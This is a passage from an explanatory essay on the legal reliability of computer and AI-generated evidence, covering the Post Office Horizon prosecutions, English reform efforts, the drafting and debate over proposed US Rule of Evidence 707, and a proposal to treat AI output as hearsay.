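of the branches. But 40 branches show a shortfall, and Horizon is wrong about

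20 ÷ 40 = 50%

of those. When prosecutors start from the computer's own alarms, trigger inputs become far more common in their cases than in ordinary use. A system's excellent general record is then weak evidence against the person accused.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £75,000. She blamed Horizon but could not identify the fault, and judges had turned down her requests for more of its records. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, argues that the presumption was unreasonably difficult for sub-postmasters to rebut, especially in private prosecutions, because they were not computer experts and lacked the accounting skills to locate faults.

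About 550 sub-postmasters eventually exposed the faults in Horizon by suing the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court ruled on the system's reliability in *Bates v Post Office*. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that the faults could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He called the version in use until about 2010 "not remotely robust" and found that its successor, though better, also had many faults.

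The Post Office's expert had used statistics to argue that such faults were too rare to explain more than a small part of the claimants' losses. Fraser gave this argument no weight because the calculation relied on assumptions that nobody could support. The experts learned much more from Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing.

Biles reports in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* that Horizon's failures led to more than 700 prosecutions. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems, and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports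 that the government's benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and that in July 2026 it still faced complaints about slow reviews of those cases.

The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. Many defendants could have rebutted it if the Post Office had disclosed the faults it knew about. But the presumption gave the Post Office little reason to look for faults, because it could rely on Horizon's figures until a defendant found one.

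### Attempts to change the English rule

In January 2025, the British Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The call closed that April. In September 2026, the ministry's web page still showed no outcome.

Members of the House of Lords have pressed for faster action. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti and three other peers proposed an amendment on computer evidence to the Victims and Courts Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). By March, the discussion had turned to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. One peer complained that this approach kept the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate. GRIP's *UK minister hints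 at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

Bringing back section 69 would not be enough. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, who supported the amendment, told the Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whose conviction had just been overturned. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force.

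The ministry worries that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. This concern is reasonable because so many prosecutions now involve undisputed phone records or camera footage. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* proposes shifting the burden to prosecutors but dividing computer evidence into three tiers of scrutiny. It describes both section 69 and the presumption as outdated, partly because police now use AI models that deal in probabilities. Such a model can run exactly as designed and still be wrong, so asking whether the computer was working doesn't help much.

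Nine specialists had already sent the ministry recommendations in 2020. They included Mason and Bev Littlewood, who co-wrote the work on testing highly reliable software. The group wanted a party relying on computer records to first disclose the system's known faults, error reports and changes. Such disclosure would have helped the sub-postmasters a great deal, because Fujitsu had recorded many of Horizon's faults, but it would not reveal faults the developer had not yet found.

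### Proposed Rule 707

American courts can admit a machine's output on fairly thin evidence if no expert presents it. One rule of evidence requires only enough proof for a jury to find the process accurate. Another lets a party submit a written certificate instead of calling a live witness, much as section 69 did. Furman explains that this second rule establishes the output's authenticity but not its reliability.

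Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements, according to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

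Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers who testified at the first hearing, in January 2026, were skeptical. By the February deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The committee then considered three redrafts, which differed mainly in when they required an expert. The first required the proponent to use an expert to prove to the judge that the output was reliable. The second normally required an expert, but let the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The third also required an expert to testify at trial, which would have made the new rule almost identical to Rule 702. In May 2026, members preferred the second. They included Valerie Caproni, the judge who had ordered New York's laboratory to hand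 over FST's code. The committee unanimously decided to study the draft further before publishing it again.

### The redraft and the program that is right 99% of the time

Suppose prosecutors offer a result from the hypothetical genotyping program that is right on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. The defendant's mixture is in the 1%, but nobody knows this. The redraft would apply as follows:

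| Part of the redraft | What it covers | Effect on this program |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | The output must help the jury | The program passes |
| (a)(2) | The output must rest on sufficient facts or data | It passes unless someone notices a gap in the data |
| (a)(3) | The principles and methods must be reliable | It passes, since a bad method would not be right 99% of the time |
| (a)(4) | The output must reflect a reliable application to this case | It should fail, but the judge has no way of knowing that |
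| (b) | An expert must normally explain how the system reliably produced the output | An expert who knows only the documented method could do this |
| (c) | The other side must get reasonable notice | The defense has time to test the program, but no right to a copy |
| (d) | Facts that a judge may accept without proof are exempt | A familiar program might escape the rule altogether |
| (e) | AI means a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | The program is probably covered |

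Under requirement (b), New York's analysts could have explained FST from its manual and still been wrong about which data it used. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, reads "provide" in (b) to mean that the expert would not always have to testify. A written statement might be enough, as it sometimes is in Daubert hearings today. If the expert did not testify, the defense could not ask them what independent checks, if any, anyone had made.

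The exemption in (d) could cause more trouble. Its text covers only facts that no one can reasonably dispute, such as a distance on Google Maps. But the draft committee note describes it as covering cases where "the reliability of an AI process" is beyond dispute, which is much broader. A program with a rare hidden condition might qualify after years of apparently trouble-free use. The Justice Department objects to the exemption for the opposite reason, that judges would apply it too subjectively for it to protect accepted technology.

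The definition in (e) comes from a 2020 act of Congress. A likelihood ratio is not obviously a prediction, but the note also mentions drawing inferences from data, which fits genotyping better. Horizon would probably fall outside the definition, because it mostly recorded transactions and added them up. The 2025 draft covered output from any machine, but only if the same statement from a witness would be expert testimony, and an account balance probably would not be. Neither version would clearly have helped someone in Misra's position.

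### What the committee note would add

The draft note gives judges more useful guidance than the text of the rule does. It lists considerations that would usually matter:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
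- whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works.

A validation study can give a very different error rate if its samples resemble those in the case. Suppose a program fails on 1% of all samples, and every failure occurs in five-person mixtures, which make up 2% of the total. A judge who insisted on a study of such mixtures would see an error rate of 50%. But if the failures depend on something that nobody records, the error rate will be about 1% in whatever group of samples the judge looks at.

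Reproducing the output would not expose this program's mistakes, because it repeats them every time. But the same records would let an expert rerun the sample with small changes. Cybercheck kept no such records, so it would do badly here.

The most valuable consideration may be access for the opponent and independent evaluators, which companies could provide through research licenses, according to the note. In most disputes over TrueAllele, the defense had to explain what it expected to find in the source code. Under the redraft, the defense would not have to describe a fault that nobody had found, because the proponent would have the burden of proof and a judge could count a company's refusal to give access against it. However, access is only a consideration under the note, so judges could admit the evidence without it.

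The note is weakest on systems that nobody can explain. Under the note, a judge should usually find that such a system has not been shown to be reliable. But the proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Elsewhere, the note suggests that "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate could sometimes replace the expert.

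A neural network with the same record as the genotyping program could satisfy this with its 1% error rate. The allowance would therefore help the proponent most when a hidden condition is hardest to find by inspection. The committee could improve the note by asking for a low error rate on samples like the one in the case, and for evidence that independent testers had tried to make the system fail. A careful judge might already combine the note's suggestions in this way, but the draft does not require it.

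### When the burden of proof matters

The English and American approaches lead to different results in some situations but not others:

| What the court knows about the tool | English presumption | Redraft of Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | Treat it as working | Exclude the output |
| It has a good average record and an undiscovered hidden condition | Treat it as working | Probably admit the output |
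| There is evidence of a fault that could affect the case | The proponent must prove it was working | The proponent must prove the output reliable |

The burden of proof matters most when neither side has much evidence. Many sub-postmasters were in that position, and so was anyone facing a Cybercheck report. Putting the burden on the proponent would have forced the Post Office to find evidence that Horizon worked, and someone looking for it would probably have found Fujitsu's error log.

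For a well-tested tool with a rare fault, what the proponent must produce to meet the burden of proof matters much more than the burden itself. Unlike a written assurance from the developer, validation data, version records and a working copy give the opponent something to examine.

### The dispute over whether to have a rule

The Justice Department would prefer not to have Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. She also said the committee was trying to solve a problem that had not arisen, since parties were not yet offering AI output without experts. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026).

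Nicole Owens, speaking for federal public defenders, replied that they were already seeing this type of evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool that copies data from phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, but if investigators feed it into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships between people, the AI tool is doing an expert's work. Roth added that under the current rules, a judge could admit the AI tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

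The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule on the similar ground that parties should not be able to use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

The defenders have the stronger argument. A judge who can demand an expert might not do so, particularly if the opposing party doesn't realize there is anything to question. The Justice Department's prosecutors would also often have to meet the new burden. But Shapiro is right that the committee has few examples, and a rule based on them could fit later technology poorly.

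Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term would include a computer printout. The committee responded by limiting the redraft to AI and dropping the exemption for simple instruments, which commenters had found vague. The redraft no longer covers printouts, but it also leaves out conventional software, where a hidden condition can do as much harm as in an AI model. FST's undisclosed function, for example, was a few lines of ordinary code. Shapiro also warned that many tools used in court combine AI with other technology, so lawyers will argue about whether the rule covers them.

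Another dispute was over whether the proponent should always need an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation feared that the 2025 draft would encourage unreliable evidence, and other commenters worried that it would give parties a way to use AI without an expert. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, answered that unbiased studies might prove a system reliable without an expert, and that this may become more common as technology improves. The note says the rule is not meant to encourage parties to replace experts with AI. It also suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes, because jurors can't watch a lawyer cross-examine a machine.

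Requiring an expert would help with hidden conditions only if the expert had examined the tool or tried to make it fail. If the committee has to choose, giving the opponent's expert access to the tool would be more useful than requiring a second opinion from the proponent's expert.

Others wanted standards designed for machines. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes a comment arguing that the rule should be "custom-made for its purpose", because Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human expertise. Capra objected that the same AI output would then be held to different standards depending on whether an expert presented it. As a compromise, the redraft copies Rule 702's requirements into the rule and puts the questions about training data, validation and access into the note. The note is only guidance, so the questions most likely to expose a hidden condition would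 not be binding.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has proposed an alternative, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer this, the statement would be hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom that a party uses to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay but make exceptions for statements they have some reason to trust. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit.

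The committee had thought hearsay rules were a poor fit for machine evidence, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin considers the hearsay framework surprisingly well suited to AI, and it would handle the officer's testimony about ChatGPT well.

It would have less effect on forensic tools. Experts may rely on hearsay if others in their field would reasonably do so, and an analyst could still base an opinion on a genotyping program's result. The business records exception also requires the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy. If judges applied that exception to the routine output of AI systems, the result would be close to the English presumption.

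### Where the rules stand now

The committee planned to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers at its meeting on October 15, 2026. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, one question for the meeting was whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

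Even if the committee revives Rule 707, no version could take effect until after May 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until then, an opponent who wants a judge to examine an AI tool offered without an expert has to argue from the existing rules, though the judge could still use the questions in the draft note.

American states have not agreed on a solution either. Louisiana passed a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to take reasonable care to check that their evidence is authentic, but authentic output from a faulty program would pass that check. In Canada, an Ontario committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence for civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the committee expected to release the text in November 2026.
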